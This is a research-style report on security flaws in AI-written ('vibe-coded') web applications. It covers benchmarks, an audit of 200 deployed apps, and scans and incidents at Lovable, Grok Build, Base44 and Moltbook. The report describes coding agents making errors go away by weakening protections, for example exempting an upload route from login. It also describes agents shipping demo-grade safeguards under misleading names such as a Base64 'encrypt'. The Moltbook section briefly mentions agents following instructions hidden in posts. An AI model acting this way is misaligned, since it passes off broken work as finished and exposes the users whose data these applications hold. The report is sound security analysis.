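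| *Self-Evaluation* | Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 94% | 87% | 8% |

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this range. GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of 13 points on CWEval's small functions and 64 points on LSCBench. The 8% is therefore weak evidence that Sonnet 5.5 has solved the problem, and the 72% doesn't show that nearly three quarters of all AI-written features are insecure. Jha and colleagues list shared benchmarks among the field's open needs, and the results in this table support that view.

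In most tests that compare generations of models, the more capable models write more secure code, but the improvement is uneven. Models are still much better at writing code that works than code that is secure.

### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Most of these tasks are prone to security flaws. SusVibes includes only features that a programmer once got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favored flaws whose repairs touched many lines and files. A function that formats dates gives an attacker little to exploit and would never appear in either benchmark. The scores therefore don't measure what share of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

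These tests are still relevant to a site with user accounts, because such a site requires many security decisions. Suppose it requires ten, and the agent has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, so an agent could do far better than the ones above and still leave a vulnerability in most sites of this kind.

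Another complaint is that many tests look for only one known flaw per task. This makes the code look safer than it is, since a solution can avoid that flaw and introduce a new one. To look for new flaws, Chen and colleagues also ran a scanner that searches code for suspicious patterns. On average, 11.6% of all solutions passed every check and another 4.9% failed only the scan, so the scanner flagged about 30% of the solutions that passed the other checks. When the researchers checked 120 flagged programs by hand, 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky under certain conditions and half were false alarms. If the same shares apply to that flagged 30%, about 3% of the solutions that passed the other checks had a definite new flaw and 12% had a possible one. Some solutions may also have new flaws that the scanner missed, since a pattern scanner can't detect when a program shows a user someone else's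 private record.

A test can also be too strict. If it is based on a particular repair, it may reject a different one that is just as safe. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended too closely on the original solution.

The requests deliberately don't mention security, because people who vibe-code seldom do. In SusVibes the agents did get a light, general reminder to consider security, but 79% of the best combination's working solutions still had the flaw. A more direct reminder raised the scores of three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested, though most tasks remained insecure.

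A more important limitation is that the benchmarks score the agent's code as delivered, without a person reading it or asking for corrections. This is a fair model of vibe coding, but it overstates the risk for a team that reviews its code.

The tasks also differ from what most users of Lovable or Replit build. Many come from large, established projects, and others start from a precise technical specification. At the clinic, some of the worst mistakes were in the settings of hosted services: a database without row-level rules, and a page open to anyone with the link. A benchmark that tests only the code can miss such mistakes, so researchers need to examine published applications to find out how common they are.

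## What an audit of 200 deployed applications found, and how the flaws arose

The most thorough study of deployed applications is by Deng and colleagues. It first appeared in June 2026 and was later revised. They audited 200 publicly accessible web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely, and found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them (91%).

### How they chose the applications

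GitHub has no label for vibe-coded projects, so the researchers searched for traces of two tools: a settings folder called `.claude`, which comes from Claude Code, and a line in a page's code that names Lovable as its author. They then narrowed the results:

1. 74,800 repositories had one of these traces.
2. 38,078 of them looked like real applications. They had 500 to a million lines of code, 10 to 5,000 commits and some documentation, and they weren't tutorials or examples.
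3. In 9,041 of those, AI had made the first commit and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines.
4. 8,695 of the 9,041 were web applications, and 984 of these had a working public address.
5. The researchers drew 200 of the 984 at random.

They chose 90% after looking through projects above and below that threshold. In the projects below it, people had still written substantial parts of the program. A stricter limit would have excluded projects in which a person had only edited the documentation or updated a package.

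The median program among the 9,041 has 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and the median time from first to last commit is 8.39 days. A program with both of these values would have grown by almost 1,000 lines a day. Deng and colleagues infer that people probably did not review or harden the code before publishing it. This is plausible at that pace, but the inference is based on commit dates, without asking the owners.

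### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 flaws

Each application went through four AI audits. The researchers ran two agents, Claude Code (using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6) and GitHub Copilot (using GPT-5.3-Codex), once with each of two sets of security instructions. One set came from OpenAI, and the other was a popular community collection that also runs conventional scanners. On average, the audits of one application used about 14 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 39 minutes of computing time.

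The four audits often reported the same flaw in different words, and many reports were wrong, so most of the work was sorting:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from 800 audits | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
| After an AI agent had tested whether an attacker could exploit each flaw | 1,287 |
| After two human reviewers had both confirmed the flaw | 1,186 |

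The testing agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the vulnerable code and whether anything along the way would block it. It then tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. Two authors then separately reviewed each report, the code and the site. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The study's sorting rules also excluded much of what security scanners routinely report. Detailed error messages did not count, nor did missing security headers, which are settings that make the browser apply stricter security rules. An outdated package did not count if the application never used the vulnerable part. If row-level security in the database made up for a missing check elsewhere, the researchers discarded that report. The 1,186 flaws are therefore much closer to a list of usable attacks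 than a scanner's output would be.

### How common and how serious the flaws were

The vulnerable applications had a median of six flaws, and about one in ten had at least twelve. The 200 applications are a random sample, so if the audit was accurate, probably between 86% and 94% of all 984 deployed applications have at least one flaw.

The reviewers rated severity with OWASP's method, which weighs how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. They rated 65.77% of the flaws Critical or High (18.47% and 47.30%, respectively) and only 9.36% Low. These are shares of flaws, not of applications. In one of the worst cases, broken access control on a healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information. The researchers also found a command injection flaw that could let an attacker run programs on a server and take it over.

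| Type of flaw | Applications affected | Flaws | High or Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 64% | 339 | 79% |
| Injection | 54% | 199 | 74% |
| Authentication failures | 51.5% | 176 | 71% |
| Cryptographic failures | 36.5% | 112 | 79% |
| Security misconfiguration | 36.5% | 108 | 56% |
| Logging failures | 28.5% | 64 | 16% |
| Supply chain failures | 28% | 73 | 62% |
| Insecure design | 25% | 62 | 39% |
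| Mishandled errors | 16% | 41 | 20% |
| Data integrity failures | 6% | 12 | 33% |

Broken access control was the most common problem and one of the most serious. Of these flaws, 77% were in server code, like the missing ownership check that let Ana read Ben's record. Injection flaws were split almost evenly between server and browser code.

Cryptographic failures, which include badly protected passwords and keys, affected fewer applications but had the largest share of Critical ratings, at 46%. An attacker who gets an administrator's key can use it without finding another flaw.

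Smaller applications had fewer flaws, but more for their size:

| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000–8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000–20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

The largest applications had about six times as many flaws as the smallest, in roughly 22 times as much code. Much of the extra code may do things that attackers can rarely exploit, such as laying out pages. The AI auditors may also have overlooked a larger share of the flaws in big programs, in which case the true density of flaws falls less with size than the table suggests. The owner of a small site still can't assume that it is safe, although the sample has only 15 applications of that size.

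### Eight causes

To find out how each flaw arose, two of the authors read the vulnerable code, the comments around it and the commits that had produced it. Each described in their own words what had gone wrong. They then merged the descriptions into eight causes:

| Cause | What happens | Flaws | Share | High or Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a precaution that the request didn't mention | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
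| Demo-oriented design | The agent plans a weak version that is good enough to show | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers only part of the program | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent removes an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step that the user doesn't know about | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
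| Forgotten obligations | Temporary code goes live unfinished | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

### Precautions that nobody mentioned

More than half of the flaws come from not following unstated security rules, such as checking permissions on the server, scrambling passwords before storing them and cleaning up visitors' input.

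One audited application received a reply from another service and wrote it straight into the web page. In simplified form:

```js
document.write(JSON.stringify(reply))
```

`JSON.stringify` turns the reply into text but leaves any HTML in it intact. If an attacker can get the service to repeat code, for example by hiding it in a link that a victim clicks, the victim's browser will run that code. Escaping the text first prevents this by replacing characters such as `<` with codes that the browser only displays.

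A message board in the sample had two other flaws of this type. Anyone could make the server recalculate its list of popular hashtags, because the web address that triggered the update had no login check. The board's sign-in page also forwarded people to whatever address the link contained, so a scammer could send them from the real sign-in page to a fake one.

These flaws were less often serious than most others, but there were so many that they made up about half of all High and Critical flaws.

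Deng and colleagues call this a knowledge defect, meaning that the agent or the user did not recognize what the application needed. "Knowledge" may be the wrong word for the agent's part, because when the researchers had an agent repeat such tasks, it usually added the missing rule unprompted. Agents therefore often have the relevant knowledge but apply it inconsistently.

### Weak designs for a demo, and repairs that remove a protection

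With demo-oriented design, the weak version is part of the plan. One application kept users' access tokens for another online service in the browser, after passing them through a function called `encrypt`:

```js
saveTokens(sessionId, accessToken) {
  localStorage.setItem('tokens_' + sessionId, this.encrypt(accessToken))
}
encrypt(text) {
  return btoa(text) // Base64, for demo
}
```

`btoa` converts text to Base64, a way of writing data with 64 ordinary characters. It uses no key, and any browser can reverse it with a single command. A malicious script on the page, perhaps one that arrived through the `document.write` flaw above, could read the tokens and use them to get into people's accounts. The function's name makes the weak protection harder to notice, because someone skimming the code would think the application encrypts its tokens.

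Another application saved each user's details in the browser at sign-in, including whether the user was an administrator, and relied on that copy. Users could make themselves administrators by editing it. The same project had published a test page with working production passwords filled in.

Function-fix side effects arise later, when something stops working and the agent gets it going again by weakening a protection. In that same project, uploads were failing. The agent added the upload address to the list of addresses that need no login, roughly like this:

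```js
const noLoginNeeded = ['/login', '/register', '/api/upload']
```

The owner could then upload files, but so could anyone else on the internet. The error was gone, so the owner had no reason to ask what the repair had changed.

The clinic example suggested that repeated complaints and corrections would gradually loosen an application's restrictions. The audit found 100 flaws that arose this way, 8.4% of the total, but restrictions that were missing from the start were a much bigger problem.

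### Protections that cover only part of the program

An agent may add a protection in one place and forget the others. The application with 11 unprotected addresses had code like this, shortened and with simpler names:

```js
app.use('/api/v1', requireKey, newRoutes)
app.post('/extract-frames', extractFrames)
app.post('/transcribe', transcribeAudio)
```

The first line requires a key for any address beginning with `/api/v1`, a group the agent had just created. The other two lines are older and their addresses begin differently, so the key check doesn't apply to them.

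The reverse also happens, when new code lacks a protection that the older code has. In one business application, nearly every function for AI tagging checked who was making a request and how often, but the one for tagging many items at once checked neither. Deng and colleagues attribute such gaps to memory, because an agent reconstructs the project's state from the files and messages in its current context and has no reliable record of rules that should hold everywhere.

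Automatic scanners are also bad at finding these gaps, because each line is harmless on its own. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test of coding agents by the security company DryRun, which found many flaws in logic and authorization. Scanners that search for suspicious patterns don't trace whether a check is connected to the addresses it should protect. DryRun benefits from making this point because it sells a tool that does more than match patterns, but the three lines above show that the point is right.

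Forgotten obligations are the other kind of memory failure. One example is the sign-in page that accepted any registered email address because the password check was still on a to-do list. In another application, the agent wrote a function to encrypt the access tokens of online shops, but no other code used it, so the tokens stayed in plain text. These flaws are few, but 90% of them are High or Critical because the unfinished part is often the login or permission check. They are also among the easiest to find, because the agent usually left a comment such as "TODO" beside the gap.

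### Steps left to the user, invented functions and unsafe requests

Some code is safe only if the user does something before publishing it. Here is a typical example:

```js
const secret = process.env.SESSION_SECRET || 'dev-secret'
```

The server uses this secret to sign the proof that someone has logged in. The line takes the secret from the server's settings, but if the user never set one, it uses `dev-secret` instead. The site works either way, but if it is using `dev-secret`, anyone who reads the code in a public repository can sign their own proof and enter as any user. Deng and colleagues found this mistake in the same message board whose user had published its database backups. An experienced programmer would probably know to set the secret and keep the backups out of the repository, but a beginner may not know to do either.

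Hallucination, in which a model invents something plausible, caused only 13 flaws. One application tried to encrypt its stored secrets with `crypto.createCipherGCM`, a function that doesn't exist. The call failed, but other code caught the error and carried on, so the application ran normally without working encryption. Most invented functions cause visible errors that the agent repairs, so the audit could find only the ones that remained in the deployed code.

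One of the nine flaws caused by insecure instructions was the key that an agent disguised only by shifting its characters, as its user had asked. The true number of these flaws is probably higher, because users give most of their instructions in conversation, and the researchers could see only those saved in the repository or mentioned in a comment.

This also makes the other shares less certain. Deng and colleagues had the code and its history but rarely the conversation, so they usually had to infer what the user had requested. If the agent wrote "for demo" next to a weak function, they had evidence of demo-oriented design, but without that comment the same function could easily look like a violated hidden rule. The 55.5% therefore probably includes some flaws that had other causes. The reviewers' initial labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.82), but reviewers can agree on the most natural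 reading of the code and still be wrong about how a flaw arose.

### How reliable the audit is

An audit can miss real flaws or report false ones. False reports would have to be very common to lower the 91% share of vulnerable applications much, because the median vulnerable application had six confirmed flaws and would count as secure only if the reviewers were wrong about all six. The severity ratings are less certain because they depend on the judgment of two authors, who read the AI auditors' arguments before deciding.

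To look for missed flaws, the researchers asked two outside security specialists to review 20 repositories without seeing the audit reports. The audit had already caught everything the specialists found. Suppose that in a share $p$ of all applications, such a specialist would find something the audit had missed. The chance of seeing no such case among 20 is

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

This drops to 5% when $p$ is about 14%. The researchers put the miss rate below 15%, using a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. That limit applies to the share of applications with a miss. It doesn't mean that the audit found at least 85% of all flaws, since one application could have several missed flaws and the specialists may have overlooked some too.

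The audit method also found 95.70% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop that OWASP maintains for practice. The models could have learned about many of those flaws in training, though the researchers point out that some became public only after the models' training data ended.

Claude Code wrote some of the applications and also helped audit them. The researchers used the second agent partly because a model might miss its own typical mistakes. They also compared the projects made with Claude Code to those made with Lovable, and found similarly high rates of vulnerability in both groups, with the causes in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.86).

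A bigger limitation is that all of the applications are open-source projects on GitHub, and most vibe-coded applications probably aren't. Some of the flaws, such as the backups in the message board's repository, exposed data only because the code was public. But people who keep their code private may be no more careful, and strangers can't point out their mistakes, so it is hard to say whether private applications would do better or worse.

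The code also dates from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so older models wrote much of it. Newer models do somewhat better in most laboratory tests, so an audit of applications from this autumn might find fewer flaws. But many of the older applications are presumably still online with the same code.

The researchers did not audit a matching set of applications written by people. They print OWASP's figures beside their own, with broken access control in 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data and 64% in theirs. They warn against comparing the two, because OWASP's data cover different programs and come from different methods. Four AI audits and a live attack would also find flaws in many hand-written hobby projects. The 91% figure describes the risk of using these applications, but it does not show how much of that risk comes from AI.

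### Do other tests agree?

No other team seems to have repeated the audit, but several have examined whole applications in other ways. *Vibe Coding in Practice* describes using an AI security scanner for a small check of seven early products, each 500 to 6,000 lines long. The scanner reported many of the same kinds of flaw, including missing authentication checks, secrets in the code and command injection.

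Andročec (2026) ran a more careful test in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, built six small applications from descriptions that didn't mention security. Scanners and manual attacks found 51 confirmed flaws, 13 of them High or Critical. That is about 2.2 serious flaws per application, compared with 3.9 in the audit. Both Critical flaws resembled the `dev-secret` example. The agent had written a signing secret into the code, so an attacker could forge a login or an administrator's session. Andročec had to try the attack by hand to confirm that the forged login would work, because the scanners did not show it. Six applications are too few for a reliable rate, and each description deliberately included something risky, such as file uploads. Still, the result suggests that serious flaws are not confined to old models or careless users.

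In a much larger experiment, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 build 200 applications from neutral descriptions and checked them only with automatic scanners. The scanners reported about 20 problems per application, more than three times as many as Deng and colleagues found. But most of the reports across the whole experiment concerned loose settings and outdated packages, and Andročec did not check whether an attacker could exploit any of them. In the code the agents wrote themselves, the scanners reported only 103 High-severity problems, or about one for every two applications.

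By total reports, these applications look more than three times as bad as the audited ones, but by serious flaws in the code, they look more than seven times as good. Neither comparison is fair, because the scanners count the missing headers that Deng and colleagues excluded, and they miss most broken access control because they can't determine which user owns a record. A figure for "vulnerabilities per application" means little without an account of what the researchers counted and how they confirmed it.

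In the audit, 54% of applications had an injection flaw, but two other sources report better results. A talk summary from AppSec Day Israel, a security conference, describes a test in which coding agents built several applications, none of which had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that the five agents in Tenzai's test did well at avoiding SQL injection but badly on security controls.

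Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the audit's category also includes command injection and other kinds of injection. How the applications were built probably matters too. According to the talk summary, the agents consistently sent database queries and input separately. They often failed to clean up visitors' text, but the web frameworks they used displayed it harmlessly. That protection disappears when code bypasses the framework, as `document.write` does. An application that a user has changed dozens of times has had more chances to pick up such code than one that an agent has just built from a clear description. The 54% may therefore be too high for new, simple applications. The finding on access control is more reliable, because no framework can determine which patient owns which record.

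The security company Escape examined 5,600 public applications from Lovable and similar platforms and found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, according to its *Methodology*. That is about one for every three applications, compared with nearly six per application in the audit. Escape calls its numbers a lower limit because it looked only from the outside and avoided anything that might disrupt a site. More than half of the flaws in the audit were in server code, which an outsider can't read.

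## Exposed data on the public internet: scans and individual cases

Deng and colleagues used four AI audits and two human reviewers for each application. Scanning websites from outside takes much less work. A program sends each site a few requests and records the replies, so a small company can check tens of thousands of sites. These scans can prove that strangers can read certain data, but they rarely show whether anyone has taken it.

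Security companies ran most of the scans below, and alarming results bring them customers. The headline numbers depend heavily on what each company counted as exposed.

### CVE-2025-48757 and the dispute over responsibility

In March 2025, Matt Palmer checked 1,645 web applications made with Lovable and found the same flaw in 170 of them (10.3%). Strangers could read users' names, email addresses and financial information, according to backiee's *Bad Vibes Code*. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, which is a reason to be careful with his findings. However, Lovable's objection to the resulting CVE entry is about who is responsible and does not dispute that the databases were open.

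Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the CVE entry for sites generated with Lovable up to April 15, 2025. Inadequate row-level security let strangers read and change the data in any table.

The catalogue marks the entry as disputed. Lovable holds that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The disagreement arises partly because the CVE system suits ordinary products better than platforms. The maker of a word processor can fix a flaw by releasing a corrected version for users to install. Here the flaw was in many separate databases belonging to Lovable's customers, and changing Lovable's own software would not have corrected the rules in any of them.

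Lovable has a point, because only the owner of an application knows whether a table holds opening hours or medical records, and people don't normally blame a web host when a customer publishes a client list. Legal responsibility also falls first on the business that runs the application. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Lovable-Apps* that a team whose application exposed personal data may have to report a breach under European data protection law within 72 hours of learning about it.

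One important difference between Lovable and a web host is that Lovable's agent also writes the application and its database rules. Most people who build on Lovable are non-technical, and someone who has never heard of row-level security can't check it, even if they accept responsibility for it in the terms of service.

A customer can be legally answerable to the people whose data leaked, but the platform has a better chance of preventing the next leak. Changing the platform's defaults protects every new application rather than just one customer's, including applications whose owners never think about security. Supabase made such a change in 2026, when it stopped opening new tables to the public interface automatically.

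Lovable responded by adding a security scanner. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had any row-level rule, not whether the rule was correct. A table with the rule `using (true)`, which shows every row to everyone, would have passed.

### RedAccess: 380,000 public pages, most of them probably meant to be public

RedAccess, an Israeli security company, was investigating for its customers how employees used AI tools without authorization when it came across large numbers of vibe-coded applications. In May it reported 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026).

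A later account of the company's report, The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), gives a smaller number. By its count, roughly 5,000 of the assets looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those, a little over 0.5% of all the assets, held sensitive data. This number is more precise and probably the one to use, since an asset can look corporate without holding sensitive data, as a company's public product page does.

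Axios itself verified several of the exposures, including a shipping company's application that showed which vessels were expected at which ports. PPC Land reports that a small number of applications would have let a visitor become an administrator and remove the existing administrators. RedAccess attributed much of the problem to privacy settings. Some platforms made applications public unless the owner changed the setting, and search engines had indexed many of the pages.

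The platforms mostly criticized how RedAccess had handled its findings. According to anintent, which draws on Axios:

- Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said RedAccess had given the company 24 hours before going to the press and had never provided a list of affected users.
- Lovable said it was investigating, but that the report it received had no web addresses or technical details it could act on.
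- Wix, which owns Base44, said RedAccess had deliberately withheld the addresses, and that the owners of two supposedly exposed applications had made them public on purpose.

If these accounts are accurate, the platforms could not warn the affected owners and had good reason to complain. Their complaints do not refute the finding, which Axios had partly checked. But Wix's two examples point to a weakness in the total, because a scan can establish that a page is open but not whether its owner wanted it to be. The 380,000 assets also came from a search for public pages, which would have missed any application behind a working sign-in page. The 1.3% is therefore a share of pages that were already public, and it doesn't measure how often people who vibe-code a private tool leave it open.

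RedAccess also found phishing sites on Lovable's own domain that imitated companies such as Bank of America and FedEx. Their creators intended these sites to be public.

### Claroc: 35,578 open Grok applications

Grok Build, a tool from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), turns a chat request into a web application and can publish it from the same chat. On November 10, the security company Claroc reported on 43,551 addresses of such applications. Of these, 37,571 were still online, and 35,578 of those (94.7%) opened without a login, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026).

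This percentage is the most dramatic in any of the scans but one of the least informative, because most of the open applications were games, calculators and landing pages, which don't normally need a login. According to Cornelißen's *Grok Build* (2026), about one in ten of the open applications contained internal or personal data, and Claroc rated about 2% of the cases severe or critical. It estimated from a sample that 650 to 800 applications held private data, which is also about 2% of the open ones.

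One exposed application displayed an intensive-care briefing with a patient's laboratory results. Another listed more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group, and a time-tracking tool contained the passwords of 18 accounts in its code. Six of the affected organizations were Fortune 500 companies.

Employees of SpaceXSI and its social network X had made 24 of the applications. These applications contained an onboarding plan with internal system addresses, a sales map with 594 customer accounts, and a confidential advertising proposal to a US federal agency. Claroc reported its findings on November 8 and 9, and the 24 applications then went offline. It is unclear what happened to the other customers' applications.

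The main cause was the sharing menu described in the clinic example. Grok's applications are private until someone publishes them and chooses who can open them: anyone with the link, invited users or only themselves. In Claroc's paid test account, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. The links contain random characters, which may have made them seem secret. But some services collect records of internet address lookups and make them searchable, so a stranger could find an application even if its owner had never shared the link.

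SpaceXSI disputed Claroc's account, saying that applications stay private until their makers share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts default to "only you". All of this could be true even if ordinary customers' accounts had the more open default. But if the employees' default was private, the people who made those 24 applications must have made them accessible on purpose, perhaps to show them to a colleague. A safer default would not have helped them unless they also understood that "anyone with the link" could include people they had never sent it to.

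Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* argues that the AI mostly did nothing wrong. It built what people asked for, and neither the AI nor the person using it asked who should be able to see the result. This is right for a customer list that somebody published with the wrong setting, but not for the passwords in the code, or for another application that made anyone who registered a team member with access to customer data. Those applications would have been unsafe with almost any setting that let outsiders reach them.

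### Crissy Field: how many Lovable applications leaked?

Also in November, the Hamburg security company Crissy Field published a much larger study of Lovable, produced with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. It then examined the 34,545 that stored their data in Supabase.

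Some accounts of this study mention about 4,000 leaking applications, and others tens of thousands. The company's figures, which Cornelißen and Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, give in different detail, contain both numbers. They belong to successive steps of the analysis:

| What Crissy Field counted | Applications | Share of those using Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| Used Supabase | 34,545 | 100% |
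| Sent database records to a visitor who had not signed in | 24,664 | 71% |
| Included email addresses in those records | 7,403 | 21% |
| Looked privacy-sensitive to a classifier | about 4,000 | about 11% |

The 24,664 applications all gave out database records without a login, but not all of them are leaks. This access is often intended, because visitors need to read records such as a restaurant's menu or a shop's price list.

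The number of applications with email addresses is closer to a count of leaks, but Crissy Field warns against using it as one. Some addresses are public contacts, such as a shop's customer service address, and others are test data.

The figure of about 4,000 comes from an automatic classifier that judged whether each application's data looked sensitive. It is 15.9% of the 24,664 applications that sent records without a login, or about 3,920. Ganglani gives it as 15.9% of all Lovable applications using Supabase, but there were 34,545 of those, and 15.9% of them would be about 5,500.

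The classifier counted an application only if it was at least 85% confident that the application exposed sensitive data. If it is right as often as its confidence scores imply, at least 3,300 of the 3,920 applications it counted did expose such data. The cutoff would also have excluded some applications that exposed sensitive data. "About 4,000" is therefore the best available estimate of how many applications in this sample leaked private data, though people did not confirm each one by hand.

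The exposed data included more than 80,000 profiles from a forum, more than 200,000 chat messages, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one provider had sent to its customers. These are individual finds, not totals for all 4,000 applications. The researchers made only read requests and did not download whole databases, so more data may have been exposed than they saw. They also left out Lovable's own database service, introduced in late 2025.

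Ganglani attributes the leaks to row-level security being off by default. That is likely one cause, but Crissy Field described only recurring errors in access control and withheld the details to avoid providing instructions. An owner who reads that the setting was off might turn it on and stop checking, even if the rule itself is too broad.

Lovable called it an industry-wide problem. Handelsblatt, which had received the first tips in August, reported that thieves could have been exploiting the weakness for at least a year. This does not mean that anyone is known to have taken the data.

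Two other scans support Lovable's claim that the problem is wider than its own platform. In September, the security company UpGuard published a scan of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, however they were built. It found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of those held personal data, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*. In May, Christopher Helm looked at 670 German websites and found almost half of the Supabase databases open, as Cornelißen reports. The two rates differ widely. UpGuard tested for one commonly used table, so it would have missed databases that exposed only other tables. The choice of websites probably matters too.

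### Why the percentages can't be compared

The scans put the share of exposed applications anywhere from 0.5% to almost 95%:

| Scan | What counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, 2025 | 170 applications with an open database | 1,645 Lovable applications | 10.3% |
| RedAccess, May 2026 | About 5,000 assets that looked corporate | 380,000 public assets | 1.3% |
| RedAccess, May 2026 | Over 2,000 of these with sensitive data | 380,000 public assets | 0.5% |
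| UpGuard, September 2026 | 16,326 databases with a readable table | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | 5.4% |
| Claroc, November 2026 | 35,578 applications that opened without a login | 37,571 Grok applications online | 94.7% |
| Claroc, November 2026 | 650 to 800 applications with private data | 37,571 Grok applications online | about 2% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | About 4,000 privacy-sensitive applications | 34,545 Lovable applications using Supabase | about 11% |

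This table does not establish that Lovable is five times as dangerous as Grok Build, or that Lovable has made no progress since 2025, even though its share is still about one in ten.

Suppose 1,000 applications are online. 700 are meant to be public, such as games and menus. The other 300 hold private data, and 60 of those let strangers read it. A company that counts every application that opens without a login will report 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. One that counts leaks of private data among all applications will report 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. Both figures are correct, but a clinic's patients would want to know what share of the applications holding private data leak it, which is 60 out of 300, or 20%.

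None of these scans can calculate that third number. A stranger's request to a database with sound rules usually returns an empty list, and so does a request to an empty database. From outside, a clinic's well-protected database can look exactly like an abandoned experiment, so the scans can detect leaks but can't count the applications that kept their private data safe.

The difference between Claroc's 2% and Crissy Field's 11% could therefore come entirely from the mix of applications. People who connect a Supabase database usually have data to store, while many people who try Grok Build make a game. The two companies also looked for different mistakes, Claroc for pages that anyone could open and Crissy Field for databases that anyone could query.

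The two Lovable results also cannot show a trend, because Palmer and Crissy Field chose their applications differently. Crissy Field warns that its sample does not represent all Lovable applications. Common Crawl saves only pages that are linked or otherwise discoverable, so forgotten and private projects are probably rare in the archive. Its 159,041 projects are also a tiny part of the more than 60 million that Lovable's users had created by August.

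Deng and colleagues found at least one flaw in 91% of the applications they audited. They had the code and counted any weakness an attacker could exploit, including many that an outside scan would never detect. For example, an application whose server signs logins with a secret that anyone can guess has a serious flaw, but its database may still refuse a stranger's direct request. The 91% and 11% figures could therefore both be true of the same group of applications.

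The scans are better evidence of the minimum number of exposed applications than of the share that are exposed. Thousands of vibe-coded applications were exposing private data to strangers in 2026. The scans' counts can't simply be added together, because one Lovable application could appear in several of them.

### Moltbook: a database open to readers and writers

Individual cases give a better idea than scans of how a leak begins and how long a repair takes, since scans show little of either. The cases are not typical, however, because journalists write about famous sites and companies rarely disclose mistakes that nobody else noticed.

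Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. It opened in late January 2026 and became famous within days. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that he wrote none of its code and that AI had built it from his ideas. It is one of the few well-known cases in which the builder has confirmed that the site was vibe-coded.

As in the clinic example, the cause was a Supabase database with a public key and no row-level rules. Researchers at the security company Wiz found this while browsing Moltbook as ordinary visitors. They could read about 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of the messages contained keys to other services, so the damage could have spread beyond the site.

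Each of the 1.5 million tokens let its holder act as one agent. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, so the number of leaked email addresses is a better measure of how many people the leak affected than the number of tokens.

Strangers could also change the database, including by editing existing posts. This is worse on Moltbook than on a network for people, because other people's agents read the posts and might follow instructions hidden in them.

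Wiz told Schlicht, and the team closed the database within hours, after several repairs. The first repair stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables. The researchers checked again and found that they could still change posts, and after the next repair they found more open tables. Testing only the original complaint would have missed these problems. Wiz may not have been the first to find the weakness, since another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found it independently.

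### Base44 and Lovable: when the platform itself has the flaw

A flaw in the platform can expose an app even if its owner has written correct access rules. In July 2025, Wiz found such a flaw in Base44, which the website company Wix had bought a few weeks earlier.

Companies used Base44 to build internal tools, such as staff directories and chatbots that answered questions using company documents, and could restrict access to employees. But the platform's registration system did not check whether a new user was allowed into a private application. It required only the application's identifier, which was not secret. A stranger could therefore create a valid account and enter, even where the company required employees to sign in through its own system.

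Wiz reported the flaw to Wix, which fixed it in less than 24 hours and said it had found no evidence of past abuse. Because Base44 applications run on a shared platform, the fix protected all of them without any action from their owners, whereas at Lovable thousands of owners each had to correct their own database. The shared platform also meant that a single mistake had put all those private applications at risk.

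Base44's flaw is poor evidence about the quality of AI-written code, because it was in the platform and not in the applications its AI wrote. Nobody has shown whether people or an AI tool wrote the registration system.

Lovable had a similar problem in April 2026. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) describes broken authorization that gave outsiders access to chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable denied there had been a data breach, and the summary also mentions unclear documentation.

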